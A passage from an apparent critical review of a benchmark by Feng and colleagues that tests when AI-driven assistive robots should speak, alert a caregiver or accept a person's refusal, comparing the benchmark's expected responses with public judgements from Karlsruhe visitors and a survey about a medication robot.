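Four of the five services spoke more often when nobody needed help than when somebody was in danger. On this evidence, current services are far from meeting even the benchmark's standard.

Feng and colleagues don't report checking that standard against the public's judgements either. A model proposed labels for the recordings, and human annotators corrected them using the researchers' specifications.

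Alerting the caregiver is a form of deferring, whereas many visitors in Karlsruhe wanted Pepper itself to stop the child in traffic. The two judgements may be compatible, because a caregiver standing nearby can reach the shelf in time. But the benchmark's supported movements include walking, waving and shaking hands, but nothing like catching a child, so the expected response may reflect what robots can do now more than what people would want from a robot that could catch her.

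The standard for refusals also suits some settings better than others. In a shop, it is polite for a robot to withdraw after one "no". But respondents who judged Annie's case found it more acceptable for her robot to ask again than to accept her refusal, so a developer who applied the shop rule to a medication robot would go against their judgement.
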